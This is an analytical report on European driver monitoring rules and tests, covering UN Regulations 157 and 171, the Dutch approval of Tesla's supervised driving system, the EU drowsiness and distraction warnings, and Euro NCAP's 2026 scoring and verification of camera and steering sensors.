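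The draft still had to pass a World Forum vote and the usual six-month objection period, and ETSC described it as "forthcoming" in April 2026. Another proposal, for a second supplement to the 01 series, appeared that month. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists the proposal's main change as hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads, which would have no marked pedestrian crossings, rail crossings or junctions at road level.

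### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

On 10 April 2026 the Netherlands approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under Regulation 171 (The Next Web, 2026). It was the first European country to do so, according to CBS News' *Tesla owners approved to use self-driving features in Netherlands*. The system provides assisted driving, and the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, stresses that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible.

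According to RDW, sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether her hands are available to take the wheel immediately, though they need not be on it. If she is not attentive enough, the car signals that she must show she is paying attention. If this keeps happening, she temporarily loses the use of the system. RDW concludes that reading a newspaper is neither permitted nor possible. RDW's description does not specify how many seconds she may look away, how long the lock-out lasts, or how the car determines that a hand is available, so an outsider cannot tell whether a hand holding a cup of coffee would count.

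Those details matter because RDW bases its safety claim on the monitoring. In April it wrote that "continuous strict monitoring" made the system safer than other driver assistance systems. By June, the claim in RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* had become "at least as safe". RDW's own tests took more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also checked Tesla's comparison between test vehicles that had used the system in Europe and recent Teslas without it. If the people in those test vehicles supervised more carefully than ordinary owners do, the comparison would overstate how safe the system is with ordinary owners.

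RDW also reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without "relevant incidents". That is about 600 kilometres per car, and RDW does not give the share driven with the system switched on. Deaths on Dutch roads are rarer than one per 100 million kilometres, so ordinary cars would probably have had no fatal crash over that distance either. RDW has decided to make Tesla report monthly instead of annually, which may provide more useful evidence if RDW publishes what it learns. It has withheld some information from the approval as commercially sensitive.

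The Dutch approval is provisional and uses an exemption in Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, intended for technology that existing rules do not allow. ETSC argued in a letter to RDW, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), that the system appeared to go beyond even the draft 02 series. The likely reason is that Tesla's drivers may take their hands off the wheel on other roads as well as motorways. Earlier hands-off approvals were narrower. The two that RDW mentions, for BMW and Ford's BlueCruise, were both for motorways.

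Other countries can accept the approval for their own roads. Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had done so by 12 June, according to ETSC's *Tesla "FSD (Supervised)"* (2026). EU-wide approval requires a vote by the member states, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, gave 15 December as a possible date. By then the system had been renamed Tesla Assisted Driving.

The vote would affect more than one manufacturer. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that the European Commission must propose matching amendments to Regulation 171 if member states authorize the exemption. ETSC objects that the committee meets in private. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* adds that Europe has no counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates crashes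 involving such systems. ETSC campaigns against these approvals, but this last criticism is hard to rebut, because without independent investigators most of the evidence about failed supervision stays with the manufacturer and the authority that approved the car.

An approved system can also change after its release. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reported that in November RDW accepted Tesla's request to reduce the margin by which the car may exceed a speed limit from 50% to 10%. Under the old margin, a driver could travel at 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone with the system on, and would have been responsible for the speed.

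### The EU's drowsiness and distraction warnings

EU law also requires two warning systems that work when the driver is doing all the driving. Neither system brakes, steers or stops the car.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets the rules for drowsiness warnings in vehicles that can exceed 70 km/h. The system switches on above that speed and may take up to five minutes to begin monitoring. It infers sleepiness mainly from the driving, because a tired driver makes fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones, and the car wanders more within its lane. The system must warn the driver by level 8 on a nine-point sleepiness scale ("Sleepy, some effort to keep awake") and may warn at level 7. The driver can silence the warnings, but they normally return the next time the car is started.

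This method works poorly in assisted driving because the car makes most of the steering corrections. To address this, Regulation 171 requires a separate strategy for long periods without driver input, and gives drowsiness detection as an example.

The distraction warning, under Regulation 2023/2590, relies on the driver's gaze. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) divide her view into three areas:

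- Area 1 covers the roof and the parts of the cabin more than 55 degrees to either side of straight ahead.
- Area 2 covers the windscreen and windows, with a margin of 10 degrees around them.
- Area 3 covers everything else that lies more than 30 degrees below eye level, such as her lap, the gear lever and usually the central display.

The system only has to warn the driver about a gaze into Area 3. The limit is 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, and 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. Either limit can be 1.5 seconds longer in difficult conditions that the manufacturer has declared. A phone in the driver's lap falls in Area 3, but one mounted against the windscreen falls in Area 2, where no warning is required however long the driver looks at it. Manufacturers may extend Area 3 to include such places. The driver can switch the warning off, but it comes back on at the next start.

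At higher speeds, the distraction warning lets a driver look down for less than the five seconds that the 2024 text of Regulation 171 allows before an eyes-on request. The car may switch this warning off during assisted driving if the assistance system has suitable monitoring of its own. A driver using assisted steering may therefore look at her lap for longer before the first warning than one who is steering herself. However, Regulation 171 covers glances in every direction irrelevant to driving, and its sequence of warnings ends with the car stopping.

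### The rules compared

The limits below are the longest each rule allows, and those for Regulation 171 come from the 2024 text.

| Rule | What the car senses | Lapse allowed before the first warning or demand | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157, seat and belt | Driver in the seat, belt fastened | 1 s out of the seat; none for the belt | Transition demand, then a minimum risk manoeuvre if she does not respond |
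| Regulation 157, availability | Two signs, such as blinking and head movement | 30 s | Warning, transition demand within 15 s, then a minimum risk manoeuvre if she does not respond |
| Regulation 171, hands | Hands on the wheel | 5 s, or 10 s with eyes on the road; the 01 series lets some systems omit the request | Stronger request, then a stop that begins within 25 or 30 s of the lapse |
| Regulation 171, eyes | Gaze, or head posture in some cases | 5 s | Stronger request, direct control alert, then a stop that begins within 18 s of the lapse |
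| EU drowsiness warning | Mainly steering and position in the lane | No time limit; warning due by level 8 of 9 on the sleepiness scale | Warning only |
| EU distraction warning | Gaze into the low area of the cabin | 3.5 s from 50 km/h; 6 s from 20 km/h | Warning only |

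## How Euro NCAP scores driver monitoring

Unlike the UN and EU rules, Euro NCAP's rating is voluntary, and a car with weak driver monitoring can lose only points and stars. ETSC, in *Euro NCAP* (2026), welcomed the programme's new tests but insisted that voluntary ratings are no substitute for legislation. It wants the European Commission to use the tests as a model when it next revises EU vehicle safety law.

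The tests took effect in 2026 as part of what Euro NCAP (2025) describes as its largest revision since 2009. Each car now receives a separate percentage for Safe Driving, Crash Avoidance, Crash Protection and Post-Crash Safety, and its star rating depends on meeting minimum scores in all four. Driver monitoring is worth 25 of the 100 points for Safe Driving, which also covers seat belts, controls and speed-limit recognition.

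From 2028, five stars will require at least 80% in every category, according to La Tribune Auto's *Le protocole d'évaluation Euro NCAP des technologies de sécurité embarquées profondément renforcé*. Until then, the limits for Safe Driving and Crash Avoidance are lower. A car with no points for driver monitoring could reach at most 75% for Safe Driving, so it could not earn five stars from 2028. In 2026, the points alone do not rule out five stars for such a car, as cars have earned five stars with 62%. For now, five stars are therefore weak evidence that a car monitors its driver well.

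### The states a car must detect

The thresholds below come from version 1.2 of Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), published in July.

| Driver state | What counts | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road ahead lasting 3 to 4 s | 5 |
| Short distraction | Repeated looks away that add up to 10 s within 30 s | 5 |
| Phone use | Repeated looks at a mobile phone | 5 |
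| Drowsiness | Above level 7 on the nine-point sleepiness scale, or an equivalent measure | 2 |
| Other impairment | Signs of alcohol or drugs | 2 |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 s | 2 |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 s or more | 2 |
| Unresponsiveness | Eyes not back on the road within 3 s of a distraction warning, or closed for 6 s or more | 2 |

The three kinds of distraction account for 15 points, and a driver can end any of them at once by looking up. The other 10 points are for conditions she cannot properly recover from while driving. The protocol sets no threshold for alcohol or drugs, so the manufacturer has to explain how its car detects them. An interlock, which keeps a car from starting if the driver has been drinking, earns no points here.

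Euro NCAP also distinguishes between ways of looking away. In an "owl" movement, the driver turns her head and her eyes follow. In a "lizard" movement, her head stays facing forwards and only her eyes move. A separate category, body lean, covers reaching into the passenger footwell or turning towards someone in the back.

A camera that tracks only the head can detect an owl movement but will miss a lizard movement. A driver who reads a message with her chin up could satisfy Regulation 157, but a car that missed that glance would lose points under Euro NCAP. To earn the points for a type of movement, the car must cover every location listed for that type. The list for long owl movements includes both side windows, the passenger's face and the central display.

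Half of the phone points are for detecting when the driver glances at a phone by moving only her eyes, a particularly difficult task. She may be holding the phone near the top of the wheel, in front of the instruments or against the view through the windscreen, or have it mounted on the dashboard on the side nearest her door. In some of these positions her eyes hardly leave the road, and EU law requires no warning.

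Euro NCAP's time limits for distraction warnings are stricter than EU law at low speeds but can be looser at higher speeds. Euro NCAP expects warnings from 20 km/h, with a limit of 3 to 4 seconds, while EU law allows 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. Above 50 km/h, the legal limit for looking down is 3.5 seconds, so a car that waited the full 4 seconds would satisfy Euro NCAP but break the law. For impairment, a car need only respond from 50 km/h, and it may spend up to ten minutes at that speed learning how the driver behaves.

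A car earns points for driver monitoring only if the system is on at the start of every journey and cannot be switched off with a single brief press of a button. Euro NCAP has criticized the Chinese carmaker Deepal for letting drivers of its S07 disable distraction alerts permanently. The driver must not be able to adjust the system's sensitivity. The system must also work for a wide range of drivers. The manufacturer documents this in a dossier, and test laboratories spot-check it.

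### Points for how the car responds

A car earns no points for detecting a driver's state unless it also responds. Warnings account for 7.5 of the 25 points, and the other 17.5 are for changes in how the car itself behaves.

| Driver state | Points for a warning | Points for a change in the car's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Long distraction, not related to driving | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Long distraction, related to driving | None | 2 |
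| Short distraction, not related to driving | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Short distraction, related to driving | None | 2 |
| Phone use | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Drowsiness and other impairment | 1 | 3 |
| Microsleep and sleep | 1 | 3 |
| Unresponsiveness | None | 2 |

The most valuable change for a distracted driver is an earlier response to hazards ahead. The car must issue its collision warning or start automatic braking at least 200 milliseconds earlier than for an attentive driver, to make up for the distracted driver's slower reactions. At 50 km/h, the car travels 2.8 metres in that time. Braking that much sooner, at a hard 8 m/s², can avoid a crash that would otherwise have happened at 24 km/h. If the manufacturer advances only the warning, the benefit still depends on how quickly the driver reacts.

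Lane support must prevent unintended lane departures when the driver is distracted or impaired, and intervene less, or not at all, when the driver is attentive. In CarExpert's *BMW iX3 to be among the first models subjected to tougher safety*, published before the first tests, Schram of Euro NCAP praised this approach, saying that the BMW iX3 intervened only when necessary and left attentive drivers alone.

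Regulations 157 and 171 use driver monitoring mainly to prompt the driver to re-engage. Euro NCAP also rewards cars that compensate for a driver's inattention. This help does not depend on the driver noticing a warning, and camera errors do less harm, since an attentive driver misclassified as distracted gets slightly earlier braking rather than an alarm. But these points reward protection by the car rather than control by the driver, who may not learn of a hazard until the car brakes for it.

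This approach also explains why Euro NCAP scores driving-related glances separately. A driver who checks a mirror or the instruments is doing part of the driving task, so a car earns no points for warning her about it. But she still cannot see the road ahead properly, so the car earns points for being readier to brake. Regulation 157, by contrast, counts a look at the rear-view mirrors as attentive.

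The protocol counts repeated short looks through a side window as related to driving, but a single long look as unrelated. This is probably because drivers check side windows briefly at junctions, while someone who looks out of one for four seconds is more likely to be looking at the scenery.

The raised sensitivity must last for at least two seconds after a distraction ends, or one second after a short glance. For an impaired or sleepy driver, it lasts until the end of the journey or until the car determines that she has recovered, and she cannot reset it.

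If the driver has fallen asleep, the manufacturer can have the car switch on assisted driving, because a car that follows its lane with nobody watching is still safer than one that nobody is steering. If the driver is unresponsive, the car must stop or slow to below 10 km/h while staying in its lane or moving to a safer one.

A manufacturer may also let the driver silence distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once she has acknowledged the first, provided that the car changes its behaviour as well. She could then hear one warning at the start of a three-hour drive and no more after that, although the car would still adjust its braking whenever she looked away.

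Euro NCAP lets manufacturers use the more sensitive setting in the Crash Avoidance tests too. A car's score in those tests may therefore reflect how it brakes for a distracted driver, and it may brake slightly later for an attentive one.

### One long glance

Suppose a driver is steering the car herself at 130 km/h when she drops her phone in her lap, looks down and does not look up again. The table shows how a car that earned all the relevant points would respond.

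| Time since she looked away | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 s | Gets ready to warn of a collision or brake earlier | 36 m |
| 3 to 4 s | Classes her as distracted and warns her immediately | 108 to 144 m |
| 6 to 7 s | Classes her as unresponsive and gives a distinct warning | 217 to 253 m |
| 11 to 12 s at the latest | Starts its emergency manoeuvre | 397 to 433 m |

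The last row assumes the distinct warning starts as soon as the car classes the driver as unresponsive, because the car may then wait up to five more seconds. This is faster than the 18 seconds that the 2024 text of Regulation 171 allows for assisted driving. It needs to be faster because nobody has been steering, and only lane support can stop the car from drifting until the manoeuvre starts.

If a lorry is standing 100 metres ahead when she looks down, the car will reach it before the distraction warning is due. Only the change within the first second can help her, and it may be only 200 milliseconds, or about seven metres at this speed. That will prevent the crash only if the automatic braking is already almost able to prevent it alone, but it could make the crash less severe.

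The three-second count starts with a distraction warning, so it has no obvious starting point if the driver has silenced the warnings. Euro NCAP allows manufacturers to detect unresponsiveness by other means, so a car can still handle this case, but an assessor should ask how it does so.

### Looking away for 29% of the time

A driver can also look away a great deal without reaching either distraction threshold. Suppose she takes three 2.9-second glances at her messages every 30 seconds. Each glance is shorter than the 3-second limit, and together they last 8.7 seconds, which is below the 10-second limit. She is looking away 29% of the time, and at 130 km/h the car travels 105 metres during each glance.

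If she spaces the glances evenly, she watches the road for about seven seconds between them, which may be enough to keep up with light traffic. But the thresholds do not require even spacing. She could look down three times for 2.9 seconds each, looking up for only one second between glances. Over 10.7 seconds and nearly 400 metres, she would watch the road for only two seconds. If she then watched it for 19 seconds before starting again, she would still stay below both limits.

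A car with full points would still become readier to brake during each glance. Some cars may also warn the driver, because Euro NCAP accepts other ways of detecting short distractions, and each manufacturer declares how long she must look back at the road before the count starts again. However, detecting this pattern would earn a car no extra points.

Any fixed threshold misses behaviour just below it, but a much lower one would trigger a warning whenever a driver glanced at the navigation map. Euro NCAP has reason to avoid that, since annoyed drivers switch warnings off. Under its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), Euro NCAP can withhold points if an on-road evaluation reveals serious problems with driver acceptance.

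### The Assisted Driving grading

Euro NCAP grades assisted driving systems separately from the star rating because manufacturers usually sell the systems as options. Its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) awards up to 100 points for Assistance Competence and 100 for Safety Backup, which covers system failures, sleeping or unresponsive drivers and collision avoidance. A grade of Very Good requires a total of 160 points, Good 140, Moderate 120 and Entry 100.

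The Assistance Competence score is the lower of the scores for Vehicle Assistance, which measures how well the car steers and controls its speed, and Driver Engagement, which measures how well it keeps the driver involved. A car with 90 points for assistance and 60 for engagement gets 60. With 80 points for Safety Backup, its total would be 140, which earns a Good. If its engagement score were also 90, the total would be 170, which earns a Very Good. This rule addresses the concern in Regulation 171 that drivers supervise a system less as it gets better, because raising the assistance score above the engagement score earns the manufacturer no extra points.

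Driver Engagement has four parts worth 25 points each: consumer information, system status, driver monitoring and driving collaboration. The first two measure how clearly the manufacturer describes the system and how clearly the car shows what it is doing. The system's name earns ten points if it includes "assist" or a variant, and none if it suggests automation, as "pilot" and "self-drive" do. "Full Self-Driving" would earn none of these points, while Tesla's newer name for the system, "Tesla Assisted Driving", would earn all ten.

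A system can thus earn a good engagement score largely through its documents and displays. In its grading sheet for BMW's Driving Assistant Professional, Euro NCAP (2024) gave the system 76 of 100 points for Driver Engagement. It earned 48 of the 50 points available for consumer information and system status, but 28 of the remaining 50.

The driver monitoring part of the current protocol awards 5 points for detecting hands on the wheel and 20 for detecting distraction. A car that infers the driver's grip only from steering force gets no points for hands. A hands-free system can miss all 5 of those points and still score well, because most of the score depends on the driver's eyes and head.

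Unlike the main rating, the grading lets a car earn most of its distraction points (15 of 20) from warnings alone. As under the UN and EU rules, the driver may also look away for longer before a warning when the car is steering. A car that warns her after 3 seconds in ordinary driving may wait up to 4.5. The extra time must depend on the situation. In at least one setting where her engagement is critical, such as complex traffic, the car must warn her as early as in ordinary driving.

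The grading is stricter than the 2024 text of Regulation 171 when the car can no longer monitor the driver. The car must switch off assisted driving within ten seconds of the monitoring system ceasing to work, and must not let the driver switch it back on until monitoring is available again.

A car can also earn 4 bonus points for locking the driver out of assisted driving for the rest of the journey after three distractions within 30 minutes. That lock-out comes much sooner than the one in Regulation 171. But the bonus counts towards the same maximum of 20 points, so a car can get full marks without any lock-out.

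### Steering together, and the 50% minimum

The driving collaboration part tests whether the car lets the driver steer while assistance is on. In one test, the car travels at 72 km/h in a marked lane and the tester steers as if to avoid a pothole. In another, the tester steers partly into the next lane and back. The laboratory compares the force needed to turn the wheel with and without assistance.

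Low steering resistance earns up to 5 points. The other 20 depend on whether the system keeps assisting through the pothole manoeuvre, gives way during a full lane change, and resumes by itself afterwards. A driver who has to push hard against the wheel may hesitate to correct the car, and one who loses the assistance every time she steers may choose not to steer. Of Euro NCAP's measures here, this comes closest to testing whether a driver can act, but it tests only how the car responds, not whether she would notice the pothole or choose a sensible way round it.

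If a car offers assisted driving, even as an option, it must earn at least 50% for driver monitoring and at least 50% for driving collaboration in the grading. If it misses either, it loses all 25 driver monitoring points in the main star rating, including those for ordinary driving.

A car can reach the first minimum, 12.5 points, with distraction warnings alone. The second minimum is harder to reach because, as the protocol is worded, the 20 points for how the system responds are all or nothing. A car that fails those conditions can earn at most 5 of 25 points, which is below the minimum, however well it monitors the driver.

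Euro NCAP graded nine cars in 2025, before the 2026 protocol took effect. Il Messaggero's *Euro Ncap, 9 modelli sotto esame per sistemi guida assistita* lists the Kia EV3, Porsche Macan, Renault 5 and Toyota bZ4X as Very Good, the Mazda CX-80 and Xpeng G9 as Good, and the Tesla Model S, Volvo EX30 and MG ZS as Moderate. The 2026 protocol is different, so these grades do not show which of the nine would meet the new minimum.

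### Results for cars rated in 2026

On 8 July, Euro NCAP announced that the BMW iX3 and ZEEKR 7GT were the first cars rated under the new system, both with five stars (*A new benchmark for vehicle safety*, 2026). In the table, the iX3's score comes from a Euro NCAP press release (2026), the September results from Euro NCAP (2026), and the November results from Tesla Mag's *94 % en cas de choc* (2026).

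| Car | Published | Stars | Safe Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEELY E2 | September | 5 | 79% |
| Mercedes GLE | November | 5 | 74% |
| BMW iX3 | July | 5 | 73% |
| CUPRA Raval with optional Safety Pack | September | 5 | 72% |
| BMW X5 | November | 5 | 71% |
| GWM ORA 5 | November | 5 | 70% |
| GWM H7 | November | 5 | 69% |
| Kia Seltos | November | 5 | 67% |
| AION UT | September | 5 | 66% |
| Leapmotor B05 | September | 5 | 66% |
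| Škoda Peaq | November | 5 | 65% |
| Lepas L4 | November | 5 | 64% |
| Lepas L6 and L8 | November | 5 | 62% |
| Nissan Leaf | November | 4 | 59% |
| CUPRA Raval, standard equipment | September | 4 | 58% |

These percentages are a poor guide to driver monitoring. Euro NCAP praised the CUPRA Raval for "robust" monitoring, yet with standard equipment it has the lowest Safe Driving score in the table. One of its weaknesses was its inability to detect a child left in the car. The Škoda Peaq also lacks child detection, and ecomento's *Euro NCAP* (2026) reports that it does not recognize passengers sitting in dangerous positions. The GEELY E2, which has the highest score, gained points for child detection and physical controls.

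Euro NCAP's *BMW iX3* (2026) reports that the car's monitoring scored well for both distraction and impairment. ANCAP, the Australasian programme that shares test results with Euro NCAP, considered the car particularly strong on fatigue and impairment, according to AfMA's *BMW iX3 earns five star safety rating under new ANCAP criteria*. 24 Chasa's *9 коли са отличници в последните краш тестове* reports that the BMW X5's lane support adapts to the driver's fatigue. Euro NCAP publishes a detailed breakdown for each car on its website, which is more useful than the star rating for comparing driver monitoring.

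## Testing whether the sensors detect the driver's state

A rule that lets drivers look away for up to five seconds works only if the car can detect when their eyes leave the road and when they return. Each sensor measures a physical quantity, such as the force on the steering wheel or the light reflected from an eye, and software infers the driver's state from it.

| Signal | What the sensor measures | What the software infers | Typical failure |
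|---|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Twisting force on the wheel | The driver is holding the wheel | A still hand applies no force |
| Capacitive touch | Change in an electric field around the rim | A hand is touching the wheel | Gloves or very dry skin may weaken the signal |
| Infrared camera, head | Angle of the face | The driver is looking that way | The eyes move while the head stays still |
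| Infrared camera, eyes | Position of the pupils, gap between the eyelids | Gaze direction, sleep | Sunglasses or glare hide the eyes |
| Steering and lane position | Size and speed of corrections, drift within the lane | Drowsiness | Crosswind or a rough road has the same effect |

### Hands on the wheel

Drivers constantly make small corrections as they steer, so a car with a torque sensor treats a slight, varying force as the sign of a hand on the wheel. With assistance on and a straight road ahead, a driver has little to correct. If she rests a hand lightly on the rim, the sensor may register nothing, and the car will prompt her to hold the wheel even though she already is. The opposite error occurs when something other than a hand, such as a weight fixed to the rim, supplies the force.

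A capacitive sensor avoids the first problem because even a still hand changes the electric field around the rim. Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) warns that touch controls may not respond to cold, dry or calloused fingers, or to non-conductive gloves. A steering wheel that works on the same principle could have similar trouble, though a palm is a larger area to detect than a fingertip.

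### Head and eyes

Driver-facing cameras supply their own infrared light, which the driver cannot see, so they also work at night. The simulator study *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (2025) used a typical arrangement, with a camera behind the steering wheel that took 60 images a second. For each image, software logged the angles of the face, how far the eyes were open in millimetres, and the horizontal and vertical direction of gaze.

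The car then has to identify what lies in that direction. If the software's estimate of the angle is off by 5 degrees, the estimated point of gaze on a dashboard 70 centimetres away moves by about 6 centimetres. The software could then confuse a phone at the top of the wheel with the instruments behind it.

Eye tracking is the most accurate method, according to the European Commission's *Report on Advanced Driver Distraction Warning systems*, an early study for the EU's distraction rules. Head angle gives only a rough estimate of gaze because it misses "lizard" movements, in which the eyes move but the head doesn't. Some cars therefore track the eyes and switch to head angle when the eyes are hidden. This works well for a one-second look over the shoulder but badly when sunglasses block infrared light, since the car may then have to rely on head angle for hours.

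The suppliers and carmakers interviewed for that study disagreed about what hides the eyes. One would name glasses as a problem but not make-up, and another would say the reverse. A list of one car's weaknesses may therefore not apply to another car.

*Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a TRL review for the British government, reports industry's view that cameras had improved greatly over the previous two or three years. It also cites the manual for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, according to which the system is unavailable if the camera cannot capture the driver's eyes or if the driver wears extremely dark or polarising glasses.

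A system can measure a driver's gaze correctly and still wrongly conclude that she is distracted. A driver waiting to turn onto a busy road may look out of the side window for a long time because she needs a gap in the traffic. Some cars use the indicator and the speed to recognize this situation. Drivers can also notice movement ahead while looking slightly to one side, and carmakers told the European Commission's researchers that people reject warnings given when they are doing so.

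### Drowsiness

Volvo launched a drowsiness warning in 2007 that used a forward-facing camera to measure how the car moved within its lane. Mercedes-Benz followed in 2009 with one that analysed steering movements together with more than 70 other factors, including crosswinds and the smoothness of the road. Deans and colleagues explain that wind and bumps can change steering in ways that resemble fatigue. These methods also tend to work only at higher speeds, and Volvo's needed clear lane markings.

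A camera aimed at the eyelids works at any speed, but it may respond late. *Drowsiness Classification in Young Drivers Based on Facial Near-Infrared Images* notes that most of the methods it surveys detect drowsiness only after alertness has dropped markedly, when the eyelids close or the head droops. Researchers have looked for earlier signs, and *Sensing Technologies and Physiological Parameters for Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection* describes a Japanese system that analyses the eyebrows, cheeks and mouth as well as the eyes.

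### The manufacturer's dossier

Euro NCAP's verification starts with a dossier that the manufacturer submits at least two months before testing. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (technical bulletin SD-201, 2025), the dossier should cover the sensors, the conditions that trigger each warning, the car's response and the results of the manufacturer's own tests.

The results give the true positive rate and the number of false alerts per hour. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the car detects, and the manufacturer measures it with short recordings of people acting out each behaviour. The false alert figure comes from ordinary, unscripted driving. SD-201 suggests values for both but states that they are not pass criteria.

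| Driver state | Suggested true positive rate | Suggested limit on false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | 80%, or 60% for eye-only glances at mirrors and instruments | 1 in 20 hours |
| Short distraction | 60% | 1 in 20 hours |
| Phone use | 60% | 1 in 20 hours |
| Drowsiness | 40% | 1 in 2 hours, shared with other impairment |
| Microsleep | 40% | 1 in 100 hours |
| Sleep | 40% | 1 in 200 hours |
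| Unresponsiveness | 60% | 1 in 1,000 hours |

A car that missed three out of five sleeping drivers would therefore match the suggested rate. SD-201 suggests no detection rate for alcohol or drugs.

SD-201 proposes 30 to 100 hours of test driving by day and the same by night, which is too little to confirm the lowest false alert rates. Even if a car drove the full 200 hours without a false alert about an unresponsive driver, its true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 67 hours, 15 times the suggested limit.

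SD-201 also defines a false alert by the manufacturer's description of distraction. If a car is meant to warn after three seconds, a warning after two counts as false even if the driver was reading a message, and a warning after three counts as correct even if she was looking for a gap in the traffic. The figures therefore measure how well the car detects the behaviour the manufacturer chose, not how well that behaviour indicates inattention.

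### Drivers and obstructions the car must cover

A car earns points only if its monitoring works for drivers of both sexes, from 16–18 to 80 years old, and from small women to tall men. It must also work for all six skin colour types on the Fitzpatrick scale and for eye openings of 6 to 12 millimetres.

A single threshold cannot suit everyone because some drivers' eyes open wider than others'. An eye that normally opens 12 millimetres is half shut at 6, but 6 millimetres is fully open for a driver at the other end of the range. The car therefore has to measure each driver's normal eye opening. This baseline may be wrong if the driver is already tired when she sets off.

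The protocol treats obstructions less strictly. For some of them, the car may stop monitoring as long as it informs the driver.

| Condition | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| Light from 1 lux (night) to 100,000 lux (bright day) | Keep working |
| Clear glasses, including thick rims | Keep working |
| Short or long facial hair | Keep working |
| Face mask | Keep working |
| Sunglasses that pass less than 15% of the camera's light | Work, or inform the driver |
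| Hat or cap | Work, or inform the driver |
| Fringe over the eyes | Work, or inform the driver |
| Thick eyelash make-up | Work, or inform the driver |
| A hand at the top of the wheel | Work, or inform the driver |

The car must give this notice within ten seconds. It may limit the sound to once per journey, but must keep a visual message on display or repeat it every ten minutes.

This duty has a gap because Euro NCAP calls a system "non-functional" only when all of it is unavailable. If sunglasses stop the car from tracking the driver's eyes but it can still track her head, the system counts as "degraded", and the wording does not require a notice. The driver could then read a phone with her head facing forwards, unaware that the car can no longer detect this.

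Talking is the only behaviour on Euro NCAP's list during which monitoring must keep working. For eating, laughing, singing, smoking, sneezing and rubbing the eyes, the manufacturer only has to describe the effect on monitoring.

### The laboratory's spot checks

Under technical bulletin SD-202, Euro NCAP tests each type of movement the manufacturer claims to cover. For each type, it randomly selects at least half of the places a driver might look that are unrelated to driving. A test driver then looks at them while driving in a straight line at 20 to 80 km/h. In each test, the driver wears a cap, a brimless hat, dark sunglasses or a face mask, chosen at random.

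Following a script, she watches the road for four seconds, then turns her head to the target within 0.48 seconds, or within 0.16 seconds if only her eyes move. For a long distraction, she holds her gaze there for up to five seconds. To imitate a microsleep, she closes her eyes for up to four seconds with her head upright, and to imitate sleep, she closes them for up to seven. The warning may deviate from the declared time by up to 0.2 seconds, or by up to 2 seconds for repeated short glances.

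Up to eight further checks test whether the car brakes, warns or corrects its steering sooner when the driver is distracted. If the car fails one, the manufacturer may argue for a repeat. If Euro NCAP agrees, the car must pass two more runs, which the manufacturer pays for.

Euro NCAP doesn't require a practical test for detecting drowsiness or impairment by alcohol or drugs, though it reserves the right to carry one out. The four points for these states may therefore depend on the dossier alone.

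### What acted glances can establish

A spot check tests the whole chain from the camera to the warning, which a dossier alone cannot do. It can expose a false claim about where the car detects a glance or how soon it responds. Several passes in a row are also reasonable evidence of reliability. If a car had an 80% chance of detecting each glance, it would pass ten independent tests only about 11% of the time.

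But this evidence concerns one driver in good conditions. SD-202 does not require a second test driver, so a car that tracks one person's eyes well may pass every test and still fail to track those of someone whose eyes open less widely. It also rules out testing in rain, in strong shadows, or while driving directly towards or away from the sun, although glare is a known cause of failure.

Acting also limits what the tests can show. A test driver who shuts her eyes on cue with her head upright is fully awake, while someone falling asleep may blink slowly and let her head sink. A clean movement from road to target does not resemble how people search for a dropped phone.

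Other procedures come closer to testing the driver's actual state. *Technical requirements for the driver drowsiness and attention warning (DDAW) systems*, part of the EU's drowsiness rules, tells manufacturers to avoid or minimise errors under real driving conditions. According to Deans and colleagues, those rules require tests with at least ten people, whose sleepiness the manufacturer rates on a recognised scale. For distraction, NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, developed a simulator procedure in which people drive with and without distracting tasks, which are scored so that drivers become absorbed in them. This procedure can measure missed lapses and false alarms with the same drivers, though a simulator does not reproduce glare or vibration.

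China's standard tests the sensors on a human driver and on a robot with artificial skin and moving eyes. The robot sits in a stationary car under a lamp that imitates the sun. The standard requires a detection rate of at least 95%. A robot can repeat a movement exactly in different light, but its results are weak evidence of how well the sensors work across the variety of human faces.

Euro NCAP's test driver drives on public roads and notes every irrelevant warning, such as a distraction alert while she is looking ahead. This is the only part of the verification where an outsider records false alarms, and SD-202 sets no minimum distance or duration for the drive.

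### Accuracy figures

Deans and colleagues found no published results from a standardised accuracy test for any system on the market. A buyer can learn that a car passed, but cannot compare two cars by how often they fail to detect a distracted driver.

The cited research figures for drowsiness detection range from 72% to almost 100% for cameras and from 79% to 99% for combined methods, and are as low as 62% for methods based on steering or lane position. Most come from laboratory studies with different test methods and data, and in many cases the subjects were pretending to yawn or to be tired. The figures therefore show what is possible under favourable conditions rather than how well detection works in a car on the road.

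*From Laboratory to Road* (2026), a pilot study of a wearable eye tracker, measured gaze error outside the laboratory. A correction calculated from indoor recordings substantially reduced the error in all 41 road scenes. Part of the error was therefore consistent, and calibration could remove it. These results do not apply directly to cameras built into cars, which are much further from the driver's eyes.

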